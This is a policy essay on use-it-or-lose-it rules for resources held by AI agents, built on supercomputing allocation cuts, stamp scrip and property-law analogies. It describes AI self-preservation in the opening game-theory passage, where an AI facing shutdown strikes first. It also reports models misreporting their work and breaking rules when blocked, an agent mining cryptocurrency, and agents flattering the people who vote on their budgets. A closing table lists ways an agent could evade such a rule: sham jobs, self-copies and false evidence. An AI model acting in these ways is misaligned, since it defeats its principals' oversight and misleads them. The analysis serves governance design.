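Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have property because they expect conflict without it. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would prefer a replacement that shares 80%. The owner will therefore want to reprogram the AI or turn it off, and the AI has reason to resist. Each side may then do best by striking first. The invented payoffs below have this structure, called a prisoner's dilemma.

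| | Humans stay peaceful | Humans attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI stays peaceful | AI 3, humans 3 | AI 0, humans 4 |
| AI attacks | AI 4, humans 0 | AI 1, humans 1 |

The AI gets more by attacking whether the humans stay peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attack (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for the humans. So both attack and get 1, although both would have got 3 by staying peaceful. Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of legal penalties would hardly help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little more to lose. They say a promise never to shut it down would hardly help either, because humans couldn't credibly commit to keeping it as AI became more capable.

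Salib and Goldstein hope that ordinary trade can keep the peace. Humans might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain leaves both sides a little better off, and an attack would end all future bargains. Suppose that future trade is worth T to each side as long as both stay peaceful. If the humans are peaceful, the AI now gets 3 + T by staying peaceful and 4 by attacking, so it does better by staying peaceful whenever T is more than 1. Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still break out in many ways.

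A use rule could weaken this incentive, because an AI gains less from receiving computing power that somebody may take back. If the AI expects to forfeit a share q of its gains from trade, peace is worth 3 + (1 − q)T to it, which exceeds 4 only if q is less than 1 − 1/T. The AI could therefore expect to lose just under 90% of its gains when T is 10, or just under half when T is 2, and still prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to be enormous, in which case a moderate use rule would not turn peace into war. But the rule would be most dangerous early on, when trade had produced little and neither side had much reason to trust the other.

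The best defence of a use rule is that an AI could avoid the loss entirely. If legislators published the use test in advance, and a holder who failed it got a warning and time to comply, an AI that used its computing power would forfeit nothing, so its q would be zero.

Human owners value property even when they can lose it by not using it. AT&T paid billions of dollars for radio licences with construction deadlines, and English councils have voluntarily registered land to get the protection of a notice procedure. Owners seem more unsettled when a regulator reopens a settled question, as the FCC did with EchoStar.

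This defence depends on the rule staying as published. Salib and Goldstein's doubt about promises not to shut an AI down applies here, because a legislature that promised a three-year limit could shorten it to three weeks once AI systems had accumulated something worth taking. An AI with only private-law rights could not vote against such a change, as human owners can. An honest AI might also need to save for years towards a large project, and its savings would look idle in the meantime. Fagundes and Perzanowski's allowance for reasonable delay would help, but only if the AI trusted whoever decided what was reasonable.

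The conflict hardly arises for today's agents, because a company that withdraws an unused quota from its own agent is managing its own property and breaks no bargain with the agent. If AI systems become owners, legislators could still distinguish what a principal lends an agent for a task from what an AI earns by trade. A use rule that covered only the loans would barely affect Salib and Goldstein's incentive for peace, but it would not limit any fortune that an AI built up through lawful trade. Alexander and Caviola count such accumulation among the risks of giving AI legal rights, though they add that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without those rights.

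## What would a use rule for AI agents look like?

A company that lends computing power, money or logins to its own agents can impose a use rule on them without a change in the law. Supercomputing centres have applied such rules to human researchers for more than twenty years. In May 2005, one US centre told its users that projects that had used less than a tenth of their allotted time would lose half of what remained (Verdier, 2005, *redistribution of underutilzed allocations June 7*).

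### Leases and idle machines

In computing, a lease is a right that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep their own copies of files from a shared server. While one computer has a lease on a file, the server won't let another computer change the file without checking with the first. If the first computer crashes, its lease soon runs out, and the server can then allow the change without finding out what happened.

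Leases work well for reclaiming resources from programs that have crashed or lost their record of what they hold, but they do little to prevent hoarding, since a program can renew a lease every minute without using the resource.

Idle machines are harder to reclaim because their owners may come back. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of Wisconsin built Condor, which ran other people's jobs on idle desktop computers. When an owner returned to the keyboard, Condor saved the job and moved it to another machine. The owner gave up only computing time that would have gone unused, much like an Idaho farmer who puts spare water in the state's water bank.

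OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also reclaims accounts and storage. It disables the account of anyone who hasn't used its computers for six months, and the user must then reapply. It can delete files in temporary storage 90 days after anyone last opened them. In cloud systems, administrators can list the permissions an account has never used, though someone still has to decide which to remove.

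### How supercomputing centres cut allocations

Researchers usually apply to a supercomputing centre for a year's allocation of computing hours. If many of them leave their hours until the last few months, the queues become very long. NERSC, the US Energy Department's centre at Berkeley Lab in California, therefore has each project estimate its use for every quarter and cuts the allocations of those that fall behind their estimates. A project that planned a slow start keeps its hours.

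In 2024 the cut was half the difference between planned and actual use. NERSC (2024) gave the example of a project with 10,000 node-hours, each an hour on one of the computers that make up the machine. If the project planned to use 2,500 in the first quarter and used only 1,000, it lost 750. According to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, the amounts change each year, new projects get a 60-day grace period, and exploratory and educational projects are exempt. Lost hours go back to the Energy Department programme they came from, and its managers can give them to another project. A project that has lost time can ask for more.

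Other centres use fixed thresholds. The table shows those for INCITE and ALCC, two programmes that award time on Energy Department machines, and for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland.

| Programme | Date of check | Share of allocation used | Cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INCITE at Oak Ridge | 1 May | Under 10% | Up to 30% of the unused time |
| | | 10% to 15% | Up to 15% |
| | 1 September | Under 10% | Up to 75% |
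| | | 10% to 33% | Up to 50% |
| | | 33% to 50% | Up to 33% |
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | Under 10% | 25% of the unused time |
| | | 10% to 25% | 15% |
| | 1 March 2027 | Under 25% | 50% |
| | | 25% to 50% | 25% |
| LUMI | Six months into a project | Under 40% | 40% of the project's resources |

At Oak Ridge, a project that had used 50,000 of its million hours by 1 May would lose 285,000 of them. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) has the same INCITE thresholds, but its *Pullback Policy* treats the figures as maximums and leaves each decision to a discussion with the project's leaders. Under ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information*, ALCC projects get two weeks' notice and can request an exemption up to a week before the cut. LUMI warns projects after three months if they have used less than 20%. It also postponed its cuts by a month after a system upgrade caused file problems,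 according to *Resource cutter postponed by 1 month*. That seems fair, since users could hardly keep up their usage during those problems.

NERSC has good reason to move time between projects, because in 2024 some had hours to spare that others could probably have used. Near the end of the first quarter, more than half of its projects had used less than 8% of their time, and more than a fifth had used none. On 1 October, only 39.7% were on pace to use at least 90% of their original GPU award by the end of the year, while 23.9% had already used that much. These figures don't show whether the threat of cuts made anyone start sooner, because NERSC gives none for a year without cuts.

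Users notice the threat. When Gerber (2025) reminded them of the next round in *NERSC Allocations Reductions on April 16, 2025*, one researcher forwarded the message to colleagues and warned that they would lose time if they didn't use it. According to *Allocation transfer notification for hadron* (Orginos, 2025), another project lost all 94,463 of its remaining node-hours in October 2025.

Low use can also count against a group that has become more efficient. Researchers on GlueX, a particle physics experiment, tuned their software early in 2025 and processed two full sets of data using far fewer hours than planned. By late December they had used 86,000 of their 200,000 hours. For 2026 they received 50,000, much less than they had requested, and Austregesilo (2025), in *NERSC AY 2026 DOE Mission Science Allocation Award*, assumed that their low use was part of the reason. This is a milder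 version of the Idaho farmer's problem with sprinklers, because Austregesilo expected the smaller award to be nearly enough and the group could apply for more if it used everything by summer.

### Computing budgets for agents

Several recent proposals would limit what AI agents can use or acquire. None would take resources away because an agent hadn't used them, but the proposals contain parts that a use rule would need. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, a 2026 paper, recommends moving from fixed limits, which don't depend on what a program is trying to do, to budgets for a particular task, which might be set in money, time, computing power or risk.

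In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) attach resource limits, time limits, and success criteria to each task. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out must fit within its own. No delegated budget broke this rule in their experiments. The contracts also cut the amount of text that models read and wrote by 90% in repetitive workflows. A use rule would likewise need to add up the quotas held by an agent and its helpers, because otherwise idle quota spread among the helpers could go uncounted.

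A use rule also needs a list of what each agent holds. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that checking a purchase against a budget doesn't settle whether the agent should be able to use what it has bought. In the paper's design, newly acquired computing power, logins and accounts go into quarantine. The system then determines what each one lets the agent do and activates it only if the task permits that. An administrator could keep the record of these decisions as the list, with a date and a purpose for every holding.

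The most elaborate scheme comes from Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*. People whom an agent affects contribute a special currency for or against letting it run for another period. The support on each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Five supporters who contribute 4 each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 produces 36. The supporters win even though they spent 20 in total and the opponent spent 36, because the formula gives more weight to the number of backers than to their wealth.

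If support is high enough and exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent receives a signed licence stating how much computing power it may use and until when. Higher net support allows more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that no vote can raise. The chip checks the licence and stops when the computing allowance is used up or the licence expires. The margin for starting an agent can be larger than the margin for keeping it running, so that small shifts in opinion don't switch it on and off.

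The licence is a lease that depends on votes, and it expires whether or not the agent has used its budget. Chandra and colleagues intend it for agents with a definite community of users and reversible effects, such as an agent that allocates electricity on a city's grid. They exclude weapons and personal assistants. The main problem they leave open is that an agent could persuade or flatter the people who vote on its budget. A use rule based on a meter would be less vulnerable to this, but any part of it that relied on human judgement would have the same weakness.

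### Choices for four kinds of holding

The first of the five parts of a use rule is the holding it covers. The table lists four kinds of holding, with one possible choice for each of the other four parts.

| Part | Computing quota | Money | Credentials | Domain names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use test | Processor time spent on the assigned task | Payment for something the task consumes | An action that the task needed | A website or mailbox that the task needs |
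| Clock | One month, or the task's normal cycle | Until the current stage of the task ends | Until the stage ends, or the longest normal gap between uses | One registration period, often a year |
| Trigger | The provider's meter | The principal's accounts | The login records | A notice to the principal before renewal |
| Afterwards | Part of the quota returns to a shared pool | The money returns to the principal | The administrator cancels the login or narrows it | The principal takes over the name |

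Computing quota is the easiest of the four to cover. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power suits regulation because it is easy to measure and its owners can deny others access. It is also easy to divide, so a provider can take back a third of a quota. The provider could lend out idle hours until the agent needs them, as Condor did, instead of withdrawing them permanently. Compulsory licences do roughly the same for patents.

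The rule for money should be gentler, because the agent or the team behind it may otherwise rush to spend what is left, as federal agencies do in September. The principal should take back unspent money at the end of a stage without counting the underspending against later requests.

An administrator can often reduce an agent's access without removing it, by replacing a login that allows changes with one that only allows reading. Domain names need more care, because if a company lets an old name lapse, a stranger can register it and receive email meant for the company. The name should pass to the principal, who can keep it registered for a few years at little cost.

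### What counts as use

The rule has to count only use for the assigned task. Otherwise an agent could keep its processors by running anything on them, including the cryptocurrency mining that Alibaba's ROME reportedly did. OLCF similarly lets people use its machines only for work within the scope of their approved project.

For routine jobs, a company could define in advance the resources each task needs, as *SysAdmin* did for its tests. That works less well for research, where nobody knows how many experiments a result will take. A failed experiment should count as use if the agent had a sensible reason to run it.

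A meter can show that an agent's processors ran for 300 hours, but not whether the work was relevant. Under a use rule, the provider could certify the hours, and a reviewer could compare a sample of jobs with the task description. Chandra and colleagues propose a similar division, in which secure hardware confirms which model ran and how much computing power it used, and an audit or a court-like process decides whether it did harm. The agent could explain its jobs but shouldn't certify them, since some models in *Instrumental Choices* misdescribed what they had done. The reviewer should come from outside the team that benefits from the quota, because that team would want to keep it.

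How long an agent can leave a resource unused before losing it should depend on the task, not on how fast the agent works. An agent may need one login for forty seconds and never again, while a bookkeeping agent may need the tax authority's website once a year. If both logins lapsed after a week of disuse, the first would last far too long and the second would lapse before it was needed again. The first could instead end with the stage of work that required it, and the second could have a time limit based on the normal gap between uses. For long projects, the principal could set milestones like those in radio licences, so that hours reserved for a big job in June don't count as idle in April.

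Agents need much less notice than people do. An agent could answer a warning within seconds, but the principal might need a day or two to check the answer.

### Reserves that should stay idle

Some holdings are useful only because they are kept in reserve, such as a backup copy of a database, spare servers that take over when the main ones fail, and an emergency login for repairing a broken system. A use rule that removed these would save a little money and make accidents much worse.

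The principal should declare such reserves in advance, with a purpose and a maximum size for each. An agent could propose a reserve but not approve it, because otherwise it could describe any surplus as emergency capacity. Regular tests can then replace ordinary use as the condition for keeping a reserve. For example, a backup might keep its exemption only if someone has restored data from it in the past three months.

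Withdrawing computing power can also stop an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* warns that this may discard the agent's plans in progress and what it has learned about its job. The provider should save a copy of both before any cut that would stop the agent.

### A quota of 1,000 hours

Suppose an agent has a quota of 1,000 GPU-hours a month and its task regularly takes 300. If the agent uses less than half of its quota in any month, the provider withdraws half of the unused part at the end of that month.

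| Month | Quota | Used | Share used | Withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 350 |
| 2 | 650 | 300 | 46% | 175 |
| 3 | 475 | 300 | 63% | 0 |

The cuts stop at 475 hours, which leaves the agent 175 more than it normally needs. Each cut sets the new quota halfway between the old quota and actual use:

new quota = (old quota + hours used) / 2

If an agent's use is steady and it starts above the threshold, its final quota is between one and a half times and twice what it uses. In this example, that is between 450 and 600 hours, however large the quota was at the start. An agent that began with 10,000 hours would have about 452 after six cuts.

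Suppose the task legitimately needs 800 hours in month 4. The original quota would have covered this with 200 to spare, but the agent now has 325 too few. If it can't get more, it does 475 hours of work in month 4 and carries 325 over. In month 5, the backlog and the usual 300 hours come to 625, so it does another 475 and carries 150 over. It catches up in month 6, two months late.

If the provider sells extra hours, the surge may cost very little. Suppose a reserved hour costs $2 whether or not the agent uses it, and an hour at short notice costs $3. The original quota costs $2,000 a month. The reduced quota costs $950, and 325 extra hours bring the bill for the surge month to $1,925, slightly less than before. In an ordinary month the principal saves $1,050. Even if extra hours cost $6, the surge month would come to $2,900, and one ordinary month's savings would more than cover the extra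 $900.

Delay may do more damage than the bill, particularly if the surge is an emergency. A shortage could also lead an agent to break rules, as happened in *Instrumental Choices* when the official route was blocked. A company that cuts quotas therefore needs a quick, legitimate way for agents to ask for more.

Smaller cuts would make such shortages less common. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* describes how a US energy laboratory stops cuts from compounding. If a project has already lost 10,000 units and the total cut due by midyear is 25,000, it loses only 15,000 more. Under the same method, the agent would lose only half of its original 700 unused hours, however many months passed. Its quota would stay at 650, and the surge would leave it 150 hours short instead of 325.

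The threshold at half the quota has another drawback. An agent that uses 499 of its 1,000 hours loses about 250, while one that uses 500 loses nothing, so one pointless hour of use can save about 250 hours of quota. NERSC's 2024 formula avoids this. With a target of half the quota, the provider would withdraw half of any shortfall below 500 hours. An agent that used 300 would lose 100, and one that used 499 would lose half an hour. However, this formula recovers idle hours more slowly. If the agent kept using 300 hours, its quota would fall to 900, then 825, then about 769, and approach 600 without reaching it.

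### Constitutions drafted by language models

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models draft rules for an imaginary nation of AI agents. In each session, one model played all the members of an assembly, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. Half the sessions also had an authoritarian member. The debaters proposed articles separately, reacted to each other's proposals and made final arguments. The secretary then drafted a constitution, and the debaters voted on it clause by clause. Six families of models produced 40 constitutions, with 627 clauses in total.

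One clause says that agents "shall contribute a baseline voluntary share of idle compute" to a commons, which leaves it unclear whether the contribution is compulsory. The share is 2%, and agents with a lasting surplus may pledge another 5%. The clause doesn't make clear what the percentages apply to, but if it is idle hours, the agent with 700 would give up 14 hours, or 49 with the optional pledge. The use rule above would withdraw 350 in the first month. Clauses about shared resources were also rare, making up only 2.7% of the total when Ricaud and Galushko had other models redraft the constitutions from the debates.

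A guaranteed minimum of computing power was far more common, and Ricaud and Galushko list it among the five main topics. This isn't evidence that AI agents want computing power, because the models had instructions to include positive rights and protections for vulnerable groups, and many clauses adapted human law, which often guarantees people a basic living. The models were also playing characters in a fictional world.

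A minimum quota would still be useful in a real use rule. Without one, an agent that used none of its 1,000 hours would have its quota halved every month and would have fewer than eight hours after seven months. As *How to Count AIs* notes, cutting off an agent's computing power ends the agent. A principal may want that, but should decide it openly instead of letting a formula do it gradually. A minimum of 20 hours, for instance, would let the agent answer notices and resume work.

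The minimum should belong to the task, not to each running copy of the agent. Otherwise, fifty copies with 20 guaranteed hours each would hold 1,000 hours between them, as much as the original quota. One of the drafted constitutions lets an agent spend at most 2% of its computing power a day on copying itself, and requires 70% of the agents appointed as "resource-stewards" to approve anything beyond routine maintenance. Ye and Tan's rule for delegated budgets would be simpler, because the copies would have to share the original agent's 20 hours.

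## Would the rule limit an agent that uses everything it acquires?

A use rule limits how much an agent can keep idle, so it would not limit the total holdings of an agent that uses everything it acquires. In Kolt's example, a user told an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Suppose the agent buys goods, sells them at a profit and reinvests everything, so that its holdings grow by 10% a month. It would have about $314,000 after one year and $985,000 after two, and it would lose none of this under the rule because nothing was ever idle. Another agent that left its $100,000 untouched could lose most of it, even though it held only about a tenth of what the first agent had after two years.

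The rule could even increase the first agent's wealth. If that agent kept a fifth of its holdings in a reserve that earned nothing, it would grow by 8% a month and have $634,000 after two years. If the rule pushed it to use the reserve too, it would have $985,000, about 55% more.

Few businesses could grow by 10% a month for two years, but slower growth only postpones the problem. At 2% a month, the agent would reach the same size in just under ten years.

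A use test that counts only work on the assigned task stops some growth. A travel-booking agent, for example, couldn't justify its holdings by using them to run a shop on the side. But when the principal asks for profit, every dollar the agent reinvests counts as use, much as Locke's farmers could enlarge their estates without letting anything spoil.

### What the rule still limits

An idle holding is valuable mainly because the agent may need it later, and Turner's theorem suggests that most goals favour keeping such options open. A use-it-or-lose-it rule makes idle holdings worth less. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an agent will need a certain login, which would then be worth $1,000. If the agent can keep the login for ever at no cost, it will almost certainly need it one day, so the login is worth nearly $1,000 now (ignoring interest). If the login lapses after three months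 of disuse, the chance of needing it in time is 14%, so it is worth only $143. With a two-year limit it would still be worth $708, so a long limit does little to discourage the agent from collecting logins it doesn't yet need.

The rule also increases the effort needed to shut others out. Without it, an agent could reserve every processor in a free shared pool just to slow down its rivals. Under the rule, the agent would have to run suitable work on all of them or lose them. This makes exclusion harder only if use is hard to fake, and it doesn't limit an agent that needs every processor.

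Finally, the rule makes reserves visible, because a principal has to declare them to get an exemption. The resulting list shows how much an agent could deploy at short notice, which is useful even if nobody takes anything away. But the list leaves out resources already in use, which an agent can also redeploy within seconds by stopping one program and starting another.

### Release, use or keep

An agent with one idle unit of some resource can hand it back, pay to use it, or keep it idle and risk losing it. Let V be what the unit will be worth to the agent later, c the net cost of using it now, p the chance of losing it if it stays idle, and r the reward for handing it back. The three choices are then worth:

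- Release: r
- Use: V − c
- Keep idle: (1 − p)V

The table shows when each is best, with a reward of $20 for release.

| Situation | V | c | p | Release | Use | Keep idle | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak enforcement | $100 | $30 | 10% | $20 | $70 | $90 | Keep idle |
| Strict enforcement, cheap use | $100 | $30 | 90% | $20 | $70 | $10 | Use |
| Strict enforcement, costly use | $100 | $85 | 90% | $20 | $15 | $10 | Release |
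| Strict enforcement, little future value | $25 | $30 | 90% | $20 | −$5 | $2.50 | Release |

In the first two rows, the agent switches from keeping the unit idle to using it once the chance of loss passes 30%, so stricter enforcement alone does not make it release anything. That use is wasteful because c is the amount by which the cost of the work exceeds its current value.

Without a reward, an agent never does better by releasing an idle unit than by keeping it, since the worst that can happen if it keeps the unit is that it loses it later. A provider should therefore reward early returns, for example by giving the agent priority when it next needs extra hours. The provider can also make resources easy to get back. If an agent can get a login restored within an hour for $5, keeping the login is worth no more than $5 to it, so it has little reason to hoard the login or fake its use.

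### Acting more to keep a quota

A use rule could reward an agent for needless activity, as with water rights and airport slots. Oil and gas leases create a similar incentive, because a firm typically must drill a well by a set date or lose the lease. *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) found that firms in Louisiana's shale boom drilled a disproportionate number of wells just before the deadline.

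Hurrying firms into drilling can be worthwhile, because the royalty they pay landowners, a share of the revenue from a well, gives them a reason to delay. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimated a model of the firms' decisions and found that a deadline can offset this delay and raise the total gain to firms and landowners. A deadline for an AI agent would need a similar justification, such as other users waiting for the same processors.

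Extra activity is a more serious problem when the holding is a permission. An agent's power to delete customer records harms nobody until the agent uses it. If the agent has to delete something every month to keep that power, the rule encourages the act that the principal should worry about. Dangerous permissions should therefore expire on a fixed date, whether or not the agent has used them, and the agent should have to ask for them again.

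Ordinary property law does little to prevent overuse. Lifshitz, Gilboa and Kaplan argue in *The Future of Property* that owners' rights last forever, while their duties mostly protect present neighbours, not later generations. They would extend the old doctrine of waste, which under certain conditions forbids a holder to use a thing so that nothing is left for the next holder. An agent that shares a limited supply, such as a fixed number of database queries, might need a similar duty to leave some for others.

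### Four other limits on the same agent

The table applies a use rule and four alternatives to the agent that starts with $100,000 and grows by 10% a month.

| Limit | Holdings after two years | Does it limit productive growth? | Information needed | Cost to an honest user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use rule | $985,000 | No | Records of use and of what the task required | Lost reserves and needless work |
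| Hard cap of $200,000 | $200,000 | Yes | The total held by the agent and its copies | Profitable work above the cap |
| $100,000 for each three-month task | At most $133,100, before the agent returns it | Yes, if the principal doesn't keep raising the grant | An estimate for each task | Delay and repeated approvals |
| Charge of 0.6% a month on a self-declared price | $864,000 | Slightly | A register of holdings and prices, and how often such things change hands | The charge, and forced sales |
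| Money that loses 1% a month | $985,000 | No | Money balances | A charge on saving |

A hard cap is the simplest way to limit size. The agent reaches a cap of $200,000 in the eighth month and from then on gives the principal its profit of $20,000 a month. After two years the principal has about $534,000, including the money the agent still holds. Without the cap, the total would have been $985,000. An honest user therefore gives up about $450,000, or less if the principal can invest the profits elsewhere.

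A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether the agent is using its resources well, though someone has to choose the amount. It also allows an agent to leave $200,000 idle, so a company might cap the total and apply a use rule to whatever the agent holds below the cap.

With a task budget, the principal regularly decides how much the agent may hold instead of setting a permanent ceiling. In this example, the agent gets $100,000 for three months, returns everything including the profit, and applies for the next task. If the principal always grants $100,000, the agent never holds more than $133,100. If the principal routinely hands back the whole sum, the agent's holdings grow as before. How well the budget limits the agent therefore depends on how accurately the principal estimates what each task needs.

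### When a budget is about to run out

A tight budget can also change how much risk an agent takes. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that must stop when their balance reaches zero. In their example, an assistant's balance is its user's goodwill, and the user leaves when none remains. The assistant has 10 points and expects to give one more answer. It is choosing between two:

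- A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. On average it gains 7.
- A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100. On average it gains 4.5.

The moderate answer is better for the user. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so it treats both possible losses as a loss of 10. By that count, the moderate answer gains 8 on average and the detailed one gains 9, so the assistant picks the detailed one. A bigger penalty for disaster wouldn't change this, so the principal has to offer a better reward for a safe answer instead.

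Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that the effect depends on how much time remains. An agent with a small balance tends to take risks when the end is near and avoid them when it has a long future to protect. With a large enough balance, it picks the action with the best average result. The proofs assume a perfectly rational agent that knows the odds, though the researchers think there is already reason to believe AI agents behave this way.

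In their model, the balance rises with gains and falls with losses, so the result applies better to an agent that trades with its grant than to one that only spends it. A trading agent with little money left in the last week of its task might take a bet that could leave its principal in debt. The principal could reduce this danger by letting the agent stop early and report a loss without harming its chances of another task.

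### A price at which anyone may buy

In 1965 the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a property tax to raise revenue in developing countries, in which owners would set the value of their own property. An owner who named a low value would pay little tax but would have to sell to anyone who offered that price. *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) proposes using the tax to stop owners from holding out for too high a price.

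The best tax rate depends on how often a buyer appears who values the thing more than its owner does. Suppose such a buyer has a 30% chance of appearing each year and the tax is also 30%. An owner who sets the price $1,000 above the true value can expect to gain $300 from a possible sale but pays $300 more in tax, so overpricing brings no profit. An owner who sets the price too low risks having to sell for less than the thing is worth to them.

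Such a high tax would discourage investment. In Posner and Weyl's example, an owner can spend $75,000 on an improvement that adds $100,000 to the value of an asset. A 30% tax takes $30,000 of that, so the improvement would lose money. A 10% tax leaves $90,000, so the improvement is worthwhile, though owners will then price the asset somewhat above its true value. Posner and Weyl suggest 5% to 10% a year for most assets. For assets such as factories and houses, where investment matters a lot, they cite an estimate of 2.5%.

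This charge doesn't require a test of whether the agent uses what it holds. An agent with $10,000 worth of unused domain names would pay $720 a year at the rate in the table and earn nothing from them. Overcoming Bias' *Between Property and Liability*, a blog post on the proposal, lists this pressure on people who hold unused things as one of the proposal's benefits. Posner and Weyl count domain names and radio spectrum among the straightforward cases.

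The charge would hardly slow an agent that earns 10% a month. Its holdings would grow by 9.4% a month instead and still reach $864,000 after two years. Forced sales wouldn't shrink its holdings, because if it had to sell a server for $5,000, it could spend the money on another. The scheme moves particular things to whoever values them most, but does not limit how much any one holder owns.

The scheme may also be hard on an honest user whose holdings depend on each other. Fennell calls it "unworkable as presently conceived" for this reason, giving the example of a house that loses value if a factory replaces the house next door. Suppose an agent's business is worth $300,000 and would collapse if it lost any one of its domain name, customer database or payment software. To protect the business, the agent has to price each at $300,000, so it pays tax on $900,000. Logins can't go on sale at all,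 since no company would let a stranger buy access to its accounts.

Radio licences involve a similar choice between encouraging investment and letting better users in. In *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang describe an industry complaint that the three-year term the FCC had proposed for some licences was too short to recoup some network investments. They add that long, renewable licences have sometimes delayed valuable changes. In *Depreciating Licenses*, Weyl and Zhang (2022) propose a compromise that uses the same kind of self-declared price.

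### Money that loses value

Silvio Gesell, a German merchant, wanted money to decay as Locke's plums did. He argued that people hoard money in bad times because it keeps its value while goods rot and rust. He therefore proposed notes that would lose a thousandth of their value each week, about 5% a year, unless the holder paid for stamps to keep them valid.

The Austrian town of Wörgl applied a version of the use-it-or-lose-it rule to money during the Great Depression. According to September (2026), in *A Sustainable Miracle?*, the town first paid wages in its own notes on 31 July 1932. Holders had to buy a stamp worth 1% of a note's value each month, and could use the notes to pay local taxes. No more than about 8,000 schillings' worth circulated at once, but the town kept collecting the notes as taxes and spending them again on wages. Over the following year it repaired roads and built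 a bridge, street lights and a ski jump, for about 100,000 schillings in total. Tax revenue rose by 34%, and unemployment fell by 25% while it rose by 19% in Austria as a whole. The central bank had the notes banned, and the town withdrew them on 1 September 1933.

It is hard to tell how much of this the decay caused. Ernst Bundsmann, a professor at Innsbruck, called the experiment a bluff because the town's total income was slightly lower in 1932 than in 1931. The mayor, Unterguggenberger, replied in *The End Results of the Wörgl Experiment* that payments from the federal and provincial governments had fallen and that 1931 had included a large one-off receipt. He also acknowledged that unemployment subsidies and a provincial grant had paid for part of the works. Residents owed a lot of back tax, which gave them a temporary reason to accept the notes. Godschalk found that the rate of decay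 seemed to have little effect on how fast such money circulated.

Many holders also escaped the charge by exchanging their notes for ordinary schillings at a 2% fee, the same as two months of stamps. One report puts these exchanges at 34,500 schillings in the first nine months, and two others imply a total of 66,300. September doubts that the town could have afforded this for long, since it had reportedly set aside only 12,000 schillings to back the notes.

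In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes thought Gesell's idea sound but expected people to switch to substitutes such as bank deposits, foreign money and jewellery. *From Keynes' Liquidity Preference to Gesell's Basic Interest* disputes the defects Keynes saw in the reform. Still, the exchanges in Wörgl show that people will switch when an alternative is available. A company could easily issue its agents computing credits that lose 1% a month, but an agent might turn them into prepaid subscriptions or stored data before they lost much.

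The Cleveland Fed's *Stamp Scrip* (2008) explains that most American towns that copied stamp scrip required a stamp each time someone spent a note, rather than each week or month. This taxed spending instead of hoarding, and most of the schemes failed. A charge on agents should therefore depend on how long they hold a credit, not on how often they use one.

Even a well-designed charge on money would not limit the growing agent, which could avoid paying by spending its cash on goods before each stamp fell due. An agent that kept $100,000 in cash for two years would pay $24,000. An honest agent that saved for a $100,000 purchase in twelve equal monthly instalments would pay about $5,500, even though it had a good reason to wait.

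### Size and market power

Antitrust law deals with a firm's market power, such as its ability to raise prices or shut out competitors, whether or not its assets are idle. Posner and Weyl think every owner has some of this power. They contrast their view with that of law professor Thomas Merrill, who wrote that monopolies are "troubling only when they confer market power".

By Merrill's standard, an agent with $985,000 worth of goods in a large retail market is no cause for concern, but an agent that rented 80% of the processors available in one region might be concerning, even if it ran them constantly on useful work. That agent would comply with a use rule and might stay under a dollar cap. To limit such control, a regulator would have to measure the agent's share of the resource that others need.

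## Would AI agents evade the rule?

Nobody appears to have tested an AI agent under a use-it-or-lose-it rule. But people have evaded such rules for more than a century, and language models in other settings have found gaps in rules and sometimes exploited them. Whether an agent would evade a use-it-or-lose-it rule probably depends a good deal on how the use test is worded and how likely anyone is to check.

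### Six ways round a use rule

| Method | How people have done it | What an AI agent could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token use | Procter & Gamble shipped small batches of relabelled shampoo | Run pointless jobs on spare processors |
| Restarting the clock | Hasbro registered Monopoly again | Close an account and open a new one |
| Nominees | Companies obtained land through hired homesteaders | Spread a quota among copies of itself |
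| Uncovered forms | Holders of Wörgl's decaying notes exchanged them for ordinary money | Turn computing credits into stored data |
| False evidence | Specimen farms built fake online shops | Misreport what its jobs were for |
| Extensions | EchoStar offered faster construction in return for later deadlines | Write a plausible excuse before every deadline |

Some of these tactics are fraud, but asking for an extension is legal. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which lists ways firms could get round the European Union's AI Act, uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the blurred line between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. It also cites research that criticises the Act's computing-power thresholds as easy to game. A use test that counts only processor hours could have the same weakness.

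### Hired homesteaders

The classic accusations against settlers under the Homestead Act of 1862 are that they used nominees and faked improvements. The Act offered a settler 160 acres of public land for a $10 filing fee and five years of living on the land and improving it. Claimants had to swear that they were claiming the land for themselves and not on anyone else's behalf.

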